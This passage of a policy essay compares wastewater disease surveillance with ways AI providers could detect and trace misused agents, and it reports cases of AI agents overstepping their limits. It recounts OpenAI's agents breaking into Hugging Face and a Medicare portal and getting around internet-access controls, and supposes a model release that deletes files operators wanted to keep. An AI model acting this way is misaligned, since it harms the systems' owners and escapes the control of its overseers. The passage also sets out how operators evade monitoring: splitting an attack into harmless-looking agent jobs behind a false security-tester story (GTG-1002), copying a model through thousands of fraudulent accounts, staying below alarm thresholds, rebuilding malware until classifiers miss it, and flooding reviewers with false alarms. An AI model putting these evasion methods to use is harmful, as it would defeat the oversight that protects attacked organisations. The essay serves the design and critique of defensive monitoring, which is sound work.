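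If providers kept these records, sealed identifiers would be enough to trace most agents on hosted models. An investigator with a complaint could go from the victim's log to the account in one step, without anyone having to look at other accounts. If the records were missing, opening the seal would show only a prepaid card or a reseller's name, and staff could not recreate the information later.

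Sealing does not help investigators trace an agent that has no provider, or an operator who sets out to hide. If the agent runs a downloaded model on rented computers, the rental company may have a customer's name, so investigators would have to use the attacked organisation's log to find that company. If the operator owns the computers, investigators have only the internet address, the model hash and whatever the agent left behind.

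## Limiting who can be identified, and for what

The sealed table that lets a provider trace an attacker also covers every other customer. At 10 million agent sessions a day, it gains about 3.65 billion rows a year. In the invented hospital case, ten complaints every 100 days would lead staff to open at most 37 rows a year, or about one in 100 million. The provider needs rules to keep the other rows closed when the police, an advertiser or a curious employee wants to see them.

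Nobody has such a table for sewage, but health officials still have to decide how small a group to sample and what to test for. Both choices can make it possible to find individuals from pooled samples.

### From a treatment plant to a household

US treatment plants serve between 100 and 4 million people, with a median of 45,000, according to the National Academies' *Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2023). If one person in the median catchment is shedding a rare virus, each resident has a 1 in 45,000 chance of being the source of a positive sample. The chance was about 1 in 30 for each employee of the Wisconsin company, which had about 30 employees, and it would be 1 in 2 for each person in a couple's house.

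In *Ethical Considerations for Wastewater Surveillance Conducted by the US Department of Defense*, Smith, Agans and Kowallis (2025) warn that sampling close to the source could reveal drug use in a single household. They also note that the United States may have tested local sewage for genetic markers to confirm where Osama bin Laden was living.

Distillations' *The Murky Ethics of Wastewater Surveillance* (2023) describes a case, published in 1959, in which investigators traced typhoid in British Columbia through roadside drains to a 59-year-old woman. She lost her job handling food and had her gallbladder removed, apparently under pressure. The investigators wrote that "from being a quiet and respected citizen she becomes a social pariah." Finding her helped to stop a disease that can kill. But Brendan Moore, an English health official who had traced paratyphoid to the wife of an ice cream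 van driver, had advised in 1948 against pursuing individual carriers unless there was an outbreak, advice that amounts to an early escalation trigger.

### From disease to drugs and abortion pills

Once a programme is collecting sewage, adding another test is fairly easy. In 2001 a chemist at the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed measuring illegal drugs at sewage treatment works to learn how the drugs affect plants and animals. About five years later, a researcher at Oregon State University began a similar project, which she presented as a way to measure methamphetamine use. Australian law enforcement agencies now study sewage to see whether crackdowns on trafficking have reduced drug use. This still requires only pooled data. Distillations reports that police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan used sewage analysis to find and arrest a drug manufacturer.

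Testing for drugs can also be unfair. Smith and colleagues point out that testing on a military base would mostly sample the lower ranks, because many officers live elsewhere. Officers could use drugs just as often without anyone noticing.

The most recent dispute is over mifepristone, an abortion drug. Ms. Magazine's *No, Abortion Pills Aren’t Polluting U.S. Waterways* (2025) reports on a Texas bill that would have required the state to test its wastewater plants every three months for mifepristone and for chemicals in some contraceptives and gender-affirming treatments. Neither that bill nor similar ones in Wyoming and Wisconsin had become law by December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anti-Abortion Effort Pushes States for Wastewater Restrictions* describes another such bill in South Carolina. Kitchener and Davenport (2025) reported that 25 Republican members of Congress had asked the EPA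 how it could detect the drug. The agency's scientists answered that no approved method existed for wastewater but that they could develop one. In June 2026, 14 state attorneys general demanded closer scrutiny of the drug in wastewater (Washington Examiner, *GOP attorneys general demand abortion pill water safety tests from EPA*, 2026).

The stated reason for these proposals is water safety, and a result from a plant serving a whole city couldn't identify a patient. But once a state had a testing method and a legal duty to use it, officials could move the sampling point closer to a clinic or a home.

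### Harm to groups, and the lack of consent

A large pooled sample protects individuals better than it protects the group. In 1930 two Edinburgh bacteriologists reported more typhoid-type bacteria in the sewage of a crowded tenement district than in that of a modern suburb, and attributed the low spread in upper-class districts to the residents' "habits". Today an insurer could use such a comparison to raise premiums for a whole neighbourhood. Sampling larger areas would reduce this risk, but it can also hide a neighbourhood that needs help.

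People who use a city's sewers cannot opt out of wastewater surveillance. The National Academies consider surveillance without consent acceptable if officials minimise the risks and the population benefits. *Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in Infectious Diseases Public Health Wastewater Surveillance* (Chillag, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), written for the association of US state health officials, argues that the lack of consent gives officials a greater duty to protect the data. It cites national surveys that found strong public support for testing large areas and less support for testing specific places. An AI provider's customers have accepted its terms of use, but the patients, co-workers and correspondents whose details appear in an agent's files have not.

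US law offers little protection. Several lower courts have held that people lose their expectation of privacy once their waste enters a public sewer, as with rubbish left at the kerb. The National Academies expect courts to allow testing for disease control anyway, because a search can be legal without a warrant when it serves a special need other than law enforcement. That second argument fails if police use the results. The committee thought police were unlikely to do so, because testing a city's sewage is an expensive way to build a case against anyone. An AI provider can't rely on expense to deter police, because it can search its own database in seconds.

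### What the guidance recommends and who follows it

The National Academies recommended that CDC set up a standing ethics committee to write rules for sharing wastewater data and to judge any expansion. They also wanted a strong firewall to keep the data from law enforcement. CDC's national system already withheld public results for sewers serving fewer than 3,000 people and gave more detailed data only to health departments. The committee warned against treating any such number as permanently safe, because methods of re-identifying people improve. Besides better methods, it listed four developments that should reopen the question:

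- a court ruling that lets litigants or prosecutors obtain or use the data for purposes unrelated to public health
- any sharing with the police, or police use of the sampling equipment
- a move from whole communities to single farms or neighbourhoods
- a change in how much harm a finding would do to a community

In their 2024 report, the National Academies advised sampling individual aircraft only when there is a clear threat and a planned response, though their reason was cost rather than privacy.

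Programmes have followed this kind of advice unevenly. *Structured Ethical Review for Wastewater* (Bowes, Darling and colleagues, 2023) applied a list of ethical questions to 53 coronavirus sewage programmes from the first two years of the pandemic. The programmes had published too little information to assess 43% of the answers. That period ended before the National Academies reported, so the finding describes practice before their advice. Chillag and colleagues wrote their framework partly in response to the National Academies, but it is voluntary and consists largely of questions for officials to discuss. It also recommends that CDC strengthen its ethics infrastructure, so that work was unfinished in 2025. It is not clear whether CDC has set up the standing committee.

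Chillag and colleagues go further than the National Academies on one point, arguing that pressure from law enforcement or other agencies can sometimes justify stopping a programme or never starting it. But voluntary ethics guidance is weakest against a legislature, because a health department can't easily refuse a test that state law requires. The Texas bill would have required such a test.

### Seven rules for a provider

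A provider could adapt these safeguards as follows. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

1. Until an alarm has passed its checks, staff see figures only for groups of at least 20 customers.
2. An outside organisation holds the key to the table that links sessions to accounts.
3. The provider publishes a list of the harms that justify opening a row, and nobody uses the name for anything else.
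4. An independent panel approves each identification in advance, or reviews it within three days if lives are in danger.
5. The provider publishes how many identifications the panel approved and refused, and how many proved mistaken.
6. The provider deletes each row after a year unless it belongs to an open case.
7. The provider notifies anyone it has wrongly identified within 30 days of closing the case.

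The minimum group size makes alarms harder to check. In the earlier example, most alarms were real because the series were narrow, but those series averaged only 10 sessions a day, so none would normally reach 20 customers. The provider could let software run the narrow alarms and show staff a series only when its alarm sounds. It should count customers, not accounts, because 30 accounts may all belong to one firm. It also has to check what readers can work out by subtraction. If it publishes one figure for 23 customers and another for the 20 of them in the United States, anyone can calculate the figure for the other three.

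Publishing data about a large group can still stigmatize it. If a provider announces that most scanning sessions come from one country, other services may block everyone there. Publishing breakdowns by country or language should therefore require the panel's approval, as should publishing individual names.

Giving the key to an outsider takes time and money, since the keyholder needs staff on call at night. Separation will never be as complete as with sewage, because a provider needs its customers' names for billing and could secretly keep its own copy of the table. An auditor would have to check for copies. One keyholder for the whole industry would be an attractive target for hackers, a risk the National Academies raise about putting many cities' data on one platform.

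A published list of purposes means that staff must sometimes ignore wrongdoing. If they opened a row because of an attack on a hospital and discovered that the customer was evading tax, they would not report the tax evasion. The list controls only what the provider volunteers. A court can still order the provider to hand over records, so deleting them is the better protection against legal demands.

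If staff open rows only for complaints, severe events and emergencies, the panel would review about one case every ten days. If staff identified people whenever a count exceeded 130, it would review about 89 cases a day. At half an hour each, that is roughly 45 hours of work a day, so requiring review would rule out a trigger that loose. The National Academies recommend certain committees as a model, but those committees review proposed uses of data, not individual identifications. A judge considering a warrant is a closer precedent. A panel can start approving requests automatically, so the provider should publish the panel's refusals as well as its approvals.

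Publication can also give a provider an incentive to investigate less, because doing so could improve its figures. The provider should therefore publish the number of complaints it received alongside the number of people it identified. With only about nine cases a quarter, a breakdown by type could reveal who was involved, so the provider should publish the detailed figures once a year.

Health officials disagree about deletion too. Smith and colleagues recommend destroying leftover sewage once laboratories have tested it for the planned targets, while the National Academies want samples from airports and similar sites kept for at least three months, and ideally up to a year, in case scientists need to retest them. Similarly, a provider that deletes rows after a year can't trace an attack that a victim discovers in the thirteenth month. It can keep the pooled counts longer because they contain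 no names, and baselines need years of data.

Notifying people takes little work if mistakes are rare. The six mistaken complaints every 100 days would mean at most 22 letters a year, compared with more than 32,000 if every count above 130 led to people being identified. Each letter should list who received the person's name, so that the person can ask the police or the hospital to correct their records. The drawback is that some guilty people whom staff have wrongly cleared will also get letters, and will learn from them what drew attention.

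### The case against a second tier

Civil-liberties critics doubt that rules like these last. Mohammed Rafi Arefin, a geographer who studies sewage surveillance, told Distillations that such technology often comes with "little public debate or ethical oversight" when governments adopt it in a crisis. He expects the technology to creep into everyday life, and warns that "you won't really know what's gone wrong until it's pretty established". Arefin and his colleagues have found that researchers often tested people with little power to object. In 1962, for example, a Yale epidemiologist tested the sewage of teenage girls in custody in Connecticut without their knowledge. In 1973 South African mining companies and the government monitored the sewage of migrant workers' barracks, and health officers made some new recruits undergo rectal swabs.

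Christopher Hering, then a law student, argued in 2009 that a positive drug test in a neighbourhood's sewer could lead police to question innocent people door to door. Claire Duvallet, a data scientist at a sewage-testing company, called the technology "a potential tool of oppression", but she also thought it could help people without access to health care.

For AI agents, the objection is that the sealed table is already a form of surveillance, because it makes every session traceable. Only a promise would stop a government from using the table to get names. After a frightening attack, officials would demand a longer list of permitted purposes and faster decisions from the panel. People who know a provider can link any session to them may also stop using agents for lawful but sensitive tasks, such as looking for an abortion clinic or organising a union.

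Supporters of a second tier reply that identifying agents only for cause intrudes less than identifying every agent in advance. If every agent had to give its operator's verified name to each service it used, websites would collect names from 10 million sessions a day. With a sealed table, at most 37 people a year would lose their anonymity. The rules would also restrict a power that providers already have, as Clio's safety mode shows.

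The critics can fairly answer the first part of this reply by saying that a provider could also keep no link at all and simply suspend harmful sessions. Their objection is strongest where a second tier would require new records, such as identity checks on small customers or lists of resellers' clients. It is weaker for accounts that a provider already bills by name, because without rules the provider could look them up as it likes.

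### Evidence that would help decide

The most useful test is whether identifying operators as well as suspending their accounts prevents more harm than suspension alone. Providers could record how often the same operation returns within 90 days after each response. If the true rates were 60% after suspension alone and 30% after suspension plus identification, providers would need about 84 operations, split evenly between the two responses, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each of ten providers had one operation every 100 days, collecting that many would take a little over two years, even if they caught every one. Providers would probably identify the most dangerous operators first, so they would also have to compare cases of similar severity. If the return rates were the same, the remaining reasons to name people would be to punish them and to recover stolen data.

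An audit could test the critics' prediction of drift by comparing the list of purposes in the first year with that in the fifth, and by checking each row that staff opened against the purpose they gave. If the list grew after every well-publicised attack, or if police requests for unrelated crimes came to outnumber the provider's own cases, the critics would be right about the rules. The auditor should also check whether mistaken identifications mainly affect small firms or customers from particular countries.

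Pooled data could show whether people are afraid to use agents. A provider could count sessions on sensitive but lawful subjects before and after it announced the sealed table, then compare the trend with the trend at a provider that had announced nothing similar. A lasting drop at only the first provider would be a harm to innocent people that the count of opened rows doesn't include.

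## Planning for actors who know they are watched

Criminals can read a provider's published rules as easily as customers can. An operator who has read the seven rules above knows that staff start from pooled counts, open a row only for listed harms and delete each row after a year. Health departments can publish their methods more freely, because a virus doesn't change its behaviour when a threshold changes.

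Disease surveillance also assumes that everyone connected to a sewer contributes to the sample, that harm grows with the number of cases, and that patients mostly gain by cooperating with contact tracers. The table applies all four assumptions to a hostile operator, who uses agents to do harm, and to an agent that acts against its operator's instructions.

| Assumption | Hostile operator | Agent acting against its instructions |
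|---|---|---|
| The target doesn't react to thresholds | Fails | Mostly holds, because an agent can't usually see the counts |
| Everyone contributes data | Fails, because the operator can move to a model nobody monitors | Holds for hosted models if the provider counts its own test runs |
| Harm grows with the number of cases | Fails for a break-in, holds for copying a model | Fails for one serious act, holds for a fault in a widely used model |
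| People gain by cooperating | Fails for the operator, holds for most victims | Mostly holds, because the operator wants the agent to stop |

The disease model fits a misbehaving agent better than it fits a hostile operator. An agent on a hosted model sends the provider a request at every step, so the provider can keep a record even if the operator doesn't know what the agent is doing. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were OpenAI's own, so a first tier that counted only customers would have missed them. The Hugging Face agents also got around controls on their internet access, which shows that agents can react to a barrier. Staying below an alarm threshold would be harder, because the agent would have to know the provider's counts.

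A fault in a model could affect thousands of operators at once, much as contaminated water affects a whole city. *Syndromic Surveillance* (Stoto, 2005) describes the outbreak that inspired the field. In 1993 a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply infected more than 400,000 people, and sales of diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak. Suppose a new model release makes one agent session in 10,000 delete files the operator wanted to keep. At 10 million sessions a day, that is 1,000 such sessions a day, and each operator might think the mistake was its own. A count of deletions pooled across operators would jump on the day of the release.

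### One patient in Florida

Public health's closest equivalent to a hostile operator is a bioterrorist. In September and October 2001, someone mailed envelopes of anthrax spores to US news companies and two senators. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases. Eleven people had inhalational anthrax, and five of them died. The other 11 had the milder skin form.

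A 63-year-old photo editor at a Florida media company was hospitalized on 2 October, and two days later the state laboratory confirmed anthrax in his spinal fluid. That one result started the investigation. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) describes how staff retraced his previous 60 days and found spores on his computer keyboard and in his mailbox at work. They identified 1,114 people who had spent more than an hour in the building and offered them antibiotics. On the day the laboratory confirmed the first case, a medical provider reported a second patient, who distributed the company's mail. Staff also reviewed more than 500 intensive-care records in the county and found no other cases.

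Nine people in Florida, New York and New Jersey had fallen ill by 1 October, according to the onset dates that Jernigan and colleagues list, but no laboratory had diagnosed any of them. The photo editor was diagnosed on 4 October and the other eight between 12 and 19 October. Someone posted the letters to the senators around 9 October, so an earlier diagnosis might have warned postal workers before those letters went through the sorting machines.

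Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues (2003), in *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics*, judged that the 2001 anthrax outbreak was too small and too scattered to stand out in pooled symptom counts. Seven of the 11 people with inhalational anthrax were so ill that they were admitted to hospital at their first visit. Doctors sent the other four home with three different diagnoses, including gastroenteritis and bronchitis, so those visits would have been counted in different syndrome groups. In eight of the 11, routine blood or spinal-fluid cultures pointed to anthrax within about a day.

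Syndromic systems around Washington sounded alarms that autumn. Stoto attributes the alarms to frightened people who crowded into emergency rooms to ask whether they had been exposed, although only five people in the area were known to have become ill.

### The argument over counting symptoms

Buehler and colleagues compare two ways of detecting an outbreak, a statistical alarm and a doctor. In their example, either route leads to a diagnosis 18 hours after somebody takes blood, so whichever first gives someone a reason to take it is faster. With anthrax, the doctor has the advantage because people fall ill over days or weeks, and an early, severely ill patient is likely to have a blood test before enough mild cases have accumulated to trigger an alarm.

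The alarm has a better chance of coming before a laboratory diagnosis in an attack with tularemia, a bacterial infection that can also spread through the air. Most people exposed would fall ill within three to five days, so the case count would rise steeply. The bacterium can take five days to grow in a routine culture, and may not grow at all.

Agent misuse also varies in how easy it is to recognize from a single case. A hospital that receives a ransom demand knows it has been attacked. Forty accounts that each do one harmless-looking part of an attack are more like tularemia, because someone who reviews any one account learns little.

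In a letter to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Dembek, Cochrane and Pavlin (2004), who ran surveillance systems, objected that Buehler and colleagues had made syndromic surveillance sound ineffective. They argued that positively identifying anthrax takes about 48 hours, while a good system should detect a large rise within 12 to 24 hours of receiving the data. They also doubted that doctors would raise the alarm. In four years of US military data, doctors had reported virtually none of the outbreaks that syndromic surveillance detected, unless the disease was severe enough to put many people in hospital.

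The military record is a strong argument against relying on alert doctors. The 48-hour figure is a weaker argument, because health officials would act on a preliminary result. The letter's best examples of success involve very few patients. Connecticut asked laboratories to report a type of bacteria that includes anthrax, and this reporting could reveal a single case. In 2002 a local health director there saw two late-summer reports of neurological illness, asked for West Nile virus tests, and found the first two of the state's 17 cases. In both examples, people or laboratories were looking for something specific and did not need a count to cross a threshold.

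Simulations support the doctors, at least for anthrax. *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance* (Nordin, Goodman and colleagues, 2005) added simulated patients from releases at a Minnesota shopping mall to real records from clinics that served 9% of the area's population. It simulated 1,000 releases at each of several sizes. With a threshold set to give one false alarm every two years, the surveillance system detected 845 of the 1,000 releases that infected 20% of the mall's visitors, but only 7 of the 1,000 that infected 4%.

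Kaufmann, Pesik and Meltzer (2005) reviewed that study for CDC in *Syndromic Surveillance in Bioterrorist Attacks* and considered an attack that infected 15% of the people in the mall, or about 19,000 patients. The system would have had a 50% chance of detecting the attack by day 5, while a doctor could have made the diagnosis by day 4. The results of Buckeridge's simulation, described earlier, were more favorable to pooled data, but mainly when the alarm was sensitive.

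Nordin and colleagues chose their release dates at random. At one attack size, the share of releases caught ranged from 35% to 100% depending on the day of the week. An average over random dates therefore overstates how well a system would do against someone who chose the date. A provider might make the same mistake if it tests its alarm by injecting surges on random dates and averaging the results.

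Stoto concludes that the smallest outbreak syndromic surveillance can detect may be only slightly smaller than one nobody could miss. He adds that when a hospital sees 55 flu-like patients where it expects 50, nobody can tell which five are extra, so staff have to investigate all 55. A provider that sees 140 scanning sessions where it expects 100 has the same problem.

### An espionage campaign that ran too fast

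Pooled signals seem to work better against an operator who needs a high volume of activity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

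GTG-1002's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

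Dividing the work hid its purpose, but the activity was fast and continuous, with several operations a second at its peak. Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days staff banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. An operator who avoided detection by working at a human pace would have lost much of the benefit of using agents.

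The detection came late, however, after the group had already broken into some of its targets. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the first break-in or name the targets, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. Its records also cover only Claude, so they would not show any part of the campaign that ran on another company's model.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it covertly with Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

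Most of the prompts would have looked harmless to a reviewer. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as an honest customer might. Anthropic noticed that variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Clio's abuse cases also depended on patterns across accounts.

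News reports describe larger figures that Anthropic has since published. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* covers the company's June 2026 letter to US lawmakers, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covers Anthropic's September threat report.

| Anthropic's account | Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
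|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the peak day |

The June and September figures overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. All the figures are Anthropic's own, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report. Accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day in the June figures, which is unremarkable for one customer. They averaged about 860 each on the peak day in the September figures.

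The copying continued after it was exposed. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's September account covered copying by seven China-based laboratories since February. Some had changed their methods. According to Internazionale, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped sending bulk queries and instead passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on the answers. These conversations are as varied as ordinary use, so investigators could no longer detect the copying by its repetition. Some also contained sensitive information, so staff who read them to investigate the companies would see the private messages of people who may not have known that Claude was involved.

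### How operators can avoid a count

An operator can divide work between accounts or spread it over time. In the worked example, even a cumulative sum takes about ten days on average to catch 10 extra sessions a day, so a careful operator could run about 100 sessions and stop. The alarm limits how fast such an operator can work. This limits the harm from model copying, which needs millions of exchanges, but not from a break-in that needs five sessions.

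Operators can also automate their reactions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-linked espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software. If they had, other agents modified and rebuilt the software until it escaped detection. Fixed signatures used to slow attackers down, and this operation avoided most of that delay. The operators used this system against antivirus products, but a provider should expect someone to try the same against its classifiers. Anthropic says persistent actors continually test its safeguards.

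An operator that moves to a self-hosted model, run on its own or rented computers, no longer appears in provider data. It has to find the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model, though model copying reduces the gap in ability. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger grows if a developer releases one for anyone to download. Software that organises the steps of an attack is already public.

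Self-hosting also makes a provider's success hard to measure. If the provider counts 60 harmful operations in one quarter and 30 in the next, it may have deterred the other 30 or only stopped detecting them. Counts from decoy servers and victims, which don't depend on the provider's data, would help distinguish the two.

Finally, an operator can flood the system with false alarms. Frightened patients did this by accident in Washington in 2001. In the worked example, the provider gets about five false alarms a week. If an operator caused ten more a day and each took two hours to check, staff would have 20 more hours of work a day, and a real surge would wait in the queue. Stoto warns that too many false alarms also make staff slower to respond to real ones. Grouping alarms that come from the same accounts or the same code would reduce the work. Flooding also requires accounts and activity,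 which give investigators more to trace.

### Reporting a single severe event

None of these methods hides an attack from a victim who has noticed it, so the most useful remedy is to require reports of single severe events. The anthrax investigation started with such a report. Kman and Bachmann (2012) note in *Biosurveillance* that doctors working with laboratory staff also made the first diagnoses of West Nile virus in the United States in 1999.

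A list of reportable events should describe acts, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission or disabling the software that monitors it. A threshold like California's, which is based on casualties or dollar damage, would miss the first case of nearly every kind of incident. Reporting by act would cover both misbehaving agents and hostile operators, because it doesn't require establishing anyone's intentions or waiting for a second case.

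A single report can also reveal earlier cases. Once doctors knew that anthrax was present, they went back to patients with unusual sores. Buehler and colleagues note that two early New Jersey cases were reported only after publicity about other patients. Similarly, after a confirmed break-in, every provider would know what to search for in its old logs, but the reporting body would have to send out a description of the method quickly, without the names.

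This kind of surveillance produces many false alarms. From October to December 2001, hospitals in New Jersey, Delaware and Pennsylvania watched for anthrax across 240,160 visits and reported 464 patients with possible inhalational disease. Staff followed up 214 of them, according to *Surveillance for Anthrax Cases Associated with Contaminated Letters* (Tan, Sandhu and colleagues, 2002). Changing the reporting criteria cut the average from 18 reports a day to 3, but the proportion that needed follow-up rose only from 37% to 41%. The change saved work mainly by reducing the number of reports, so it may also have excluded some worth checking.

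Kman and Bachmann describe a US network of about 120 laboratories in which ordinary clinical laboratories pick out suspicious samples and better-equipped ones confirm them. Provider staff could likewise do the first sorting of agent incidents and send the doubtful ones to a specialist body. Some events will still go unnoticed. Services Australia, for example, didn't know about the Medicare break-in until OpenAI's email, so it could not have reported it earlier.

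### Keeping thresholds secret

A provider can publish the kinds of harm it looks for while keeping secret the exact limits that trigger a review, where secrecy helps most. If the provider reviews any account whose agents make 50 failed logins a day, an operator who knows the limit can make 49 every day without being reviewed. If the provider instead picks a new random limit between 25 and 75 each day, an operator who makes 49 has a 49% chance of a review each day and a 97% chance within five days. To avoid review, the operator has to stay below 25, which means using twice as many accounts or taking twice as long.

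Random limits help less with pooled counts, which already vary by chance. Suppose the provider lowers the alarm threshold from 130 to 115 for a randomly chosen tenth of its 500 series each day. Its chance of catching 10 extra sessions rises from 3% to about 6%, but its false alarms rise from 0.7 to about 4 a day. If it can handle 4 false alarms a day, a fixed threshold of about 124 works better, because it would catch the same 10 sessions 9% of the time.

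Secret limits also prevent customers from checking whether the provider applies its rules fairly, and a random limit will sometimes flag an honest customer whose behavior hasn't changed in months. An outside auditor should see the limits even if the public doesn't. Operators who keep testing will eventually work out a secret limit, because they learn something from each suspension. Staff could wait and suspend a group of linked accounts together, so that no single account reveals the limit. Waiting is reasonable for model copying but dangerous during an attack on a hospital, because the agents can do more damage every hour.

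### Sharing data between providers

An operator who splits work across companies can hide from all of them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of model copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own systems helped it identify who was responsible.

Wider coverage should make smaller attacks visible. In the shopping-mall simulation, clinics that served 9% of the population detected every attack that infected 40% of visitors by day 8. With 36% coverage, they could do the same for attacks that infected 10%. That result may be too optimistic, because the detection times in the two cases are identical, which suggests that the simulation multiplied the anthrax patients by four but not the ordinary ones. A larger pool of ordinary patients would normally bring more random variation.

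Suppose an operator spreads 40 scanning sessions in one day evenly across four providers, each of which averages 100 such sessions a day. If each provider sets its alarm at 130, there is about an 11% chance that at least one alarm goes off. If the four combine their counts, the average is 400 and the alarm is set at 460, but the chance is still only about 17%.

Sharing the details of suspicious sessions works much better. Suppose all 40 sessions run the same program, one that ordinary customers hardly ever use. Four providers that compare a hash, a short code computed from each program, would see the link at once without exchanging customer names. But if one provider wrongly flags a security firm's software, the firm could lose access to all four. Providers should therefore treat a match as a reason to look at their own sessions, and suspend an account only if those sessions justify it.

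### Checking identity in advance

Waiting for an alarm may be too dangerous for a few capabilities, so the provider can ask who the operator is before granting access to them. Candidates include agents that break into computer systems for testing, and detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Anthropic has tightened checks on the account types that people most often used to set up fraudulent access, including those for education, security research and start-ups.

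An advance check would have made GTG-1002's cover story harder to sustain. The provider could have asked for proof that the account belonged to a security firm and that the targets had agreed to a test, instead of accepting a claim in a prompt. A state could still set up a convincing company, but it would have to do so for each new account, which would give investigators something to trace. If one session in 1,000 needed such a capability, the check would cover 10,000 of the provider's 10 million daily sessions. Students and small firms without the required documents would lose access, so the provider would need another way for them to qualify.

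Verifying an account holder's identity does not identify an attacker who steals the account. Anthropic's threat intelligence team describes a case in which criminals took an AI access key from an organisation they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. Anyone who looked up the account would have found the organisation it was stolen from, not the criminals. Staff should therefore contact an account holder as a possible victim before treating them as a suspect, and suspend the key while they wait for an answer.

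### Should every agent be traceable?

Advance checks on dangerous capabilities would not have covered the Medicare agent. It was researching public spending on medicine, which no provider would have put on a list of dangerous work. This case is the best argument for making every agent traceable, because nobody can tell in advance which agent will go wrong, and a hostile operator will make each job look as ordinary as possible. If only some accounts could be traced to their operators, attackers would use the others. If a single event is severe enough, it may be too late to start keeping records afterward.

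The argument against universal identity checks is that they would mostly identify honest people. Serious operators already use stolen keys and fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network of resold access with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The network mixed model copying with requests from unrelated customers and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. If a stolen identity costs $10, identities for 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000, which a company that trains large AI models could easily afford. Identities for the four accounts in the hospital case would cost $40. Operators of self-hosted models would pay nothing, because nobody would check them.

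A store of verified identities would also attract thieves. The espionage operation linked to Russia took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority. If providers held passports for every customer, a similar theft could expose millions of people and supply documents for more false accounts.

The two sides are partly arguing about different measures. The sealed table described earlier links every session on a hosted model to an account, using details the provider already has. Verifying that a real person is behind each account is a separate, more intrusive step. The Medicare case supports keeping the link for every session, including a provider's own tests, but not universal identity checks, because OpenAI recognised its own agent without checking anyone's identity. The copying cases suggest that universal checks would add little against well-funded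 operators. On present evidence, the better design is therefore to keep the link for all sessions and verify identity only for the most dangerous capabilities.

Providers could test that judgement with records they already hold. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, staff could record whether the operator had passed an identity check, whether the details were genuine, and whether the work needed a capability on the high-risk list. If most serious cases came from unverified accounts that did work outside that list and used false names a simple check would have exposed, the case for checking everyone would be much stronger.
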